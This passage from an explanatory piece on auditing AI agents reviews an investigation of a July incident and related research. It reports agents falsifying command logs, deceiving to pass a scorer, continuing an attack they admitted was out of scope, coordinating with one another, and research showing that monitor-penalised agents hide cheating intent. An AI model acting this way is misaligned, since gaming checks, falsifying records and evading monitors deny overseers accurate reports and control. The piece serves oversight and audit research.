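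An ordinary comparison of the stated reward with the scorer would have revealed that OpenAI's scorer didn't check which method the agents used. Under the instructions, the agents would fail if they solved a task by any method other than the specified one. After reading a paper about the test, many agents also reasoned that a scorer would check their transcripts for this. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve as specified, and the agents put enormous effort into deception to pass a check that did not exist. A transcript alone would show only the agents' false assumption, so the investigators also needed to know how the scorer worked.

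### What motive the investigators inferred

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one expressed.

| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
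| Solutions or other agents' recorded attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program their task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts can't establish which motive was stronger, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the two most common motives. The model then picked each agent's primary motive, and the main conclusion depends on these choices. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or recorded attempts for about 30%. The investigators say they did not have time to inspect the labels closely and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

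Other evidence makes their conclusion plausible. Many agents had already decided that their task was impossible, so a correct solution would have been of little use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to abandon Hugging Face after a search found no link to its task. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

The coin-game experiments suggest a better test, in which engineers offer copies of the agent information about the scorer in one place and solutions in another, and see which the copies choose. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and did not let them query it. Most of the transcripts are also consistent with the agents broadly hoping to find something useful, since they often had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

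The investigators also could not explain where the behaviour came from. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might account for their readiness to help one another. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Deployment transcripts cannot show which past experience produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry that METR wants, which would try to trace misbehaviour to specific reinforcement learning runs and might take months.

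The terms of access affect how far readers can rely on the findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called for the access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has when it investigates accidents.

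### Whether written reasoning drives the action

A chain of thought can state an agent's goal and expected outcome in plain words, which a Q-value cannot. The model writes this text before acting, so every later word can depend on it, but the action can also depend on things the model never writes down.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning in settings where it could earn the reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

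Written reasoning can still be very useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another for cheating as it learned to write software. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the agent learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. An auditor therefore needs to know whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself.

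The two sets of results may differ partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but a long piece of cheating, such as the July attack, often requires planning, and the plan appears in the text. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

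These are reasons to take the July transcripts seriously. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, then that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue. A written admission is good evidence that the model had represented the rule before breaking it. But if a transcript contains no such admission, we can't conclude much, since models often leave out what influenced them.

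Someone with a copy of the model can test a stated reason by deleting or changing that part of the reasoning, letting the model continue several times, and counting how often the action changes. If the action stays the same despite every edit, the stated reason probably didn't produce it.

### Reading transcripts by machine

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

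Wijk and colleagues caught one analysis that missed a large part of the data for a chart and another that invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's innocent description of malicious material was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them, although they saw no specific sign of this.

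Results also changed with the wording of the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A later one found them in 96 transcripts but missed some known cases.

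Narrow questions are easier to check. Any reader can confirm that a named agent sent a particular message at some point in a transcript, but a claim about the agent's main motive depends on the reader's judgement. When an auditor reports how common a behaviour was, people should also read a random sample of transcripts in full, including ones the search did not flag. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate how many flagged cases are wrong but not how many cases the search missed.

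### Altered logs and private data

All these methods assume that the log is genuine. In about 7% of the July transcripts, an agent made the record show one command while a different one ran. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but they note that more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. The records also had accidental gaps, because the agents' computers sometimes reset and erased recent activity. One agent found messages it had no memory of sending.

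A common protection against later changes is a *hash chain*. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text changes. Each log entry $x_t$ gets the code

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

so changing an old entry also changes every code after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so someone has to store recent ones elsewhere. A hash chain would not have stopped the falsified commands, because the entries were already false when the log received them. To detect those, an auditor needs a second record from a system that the agent can't reach, such as the machine that carried out the command.

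Logs can also contain personal data, including camera images, medical measurements and private messages. The amended AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, and that law can override the six-month minimum in Article 19. Removing fields to protect people can make an explanation wrong. If a hospital deleted patients' diabetes status from its log, it would recreate the hidden cause that distorted the analysis of the sepsis simulation. The hospital could instead encrypt the sensitive fields and give the key only to an authorised investigator.
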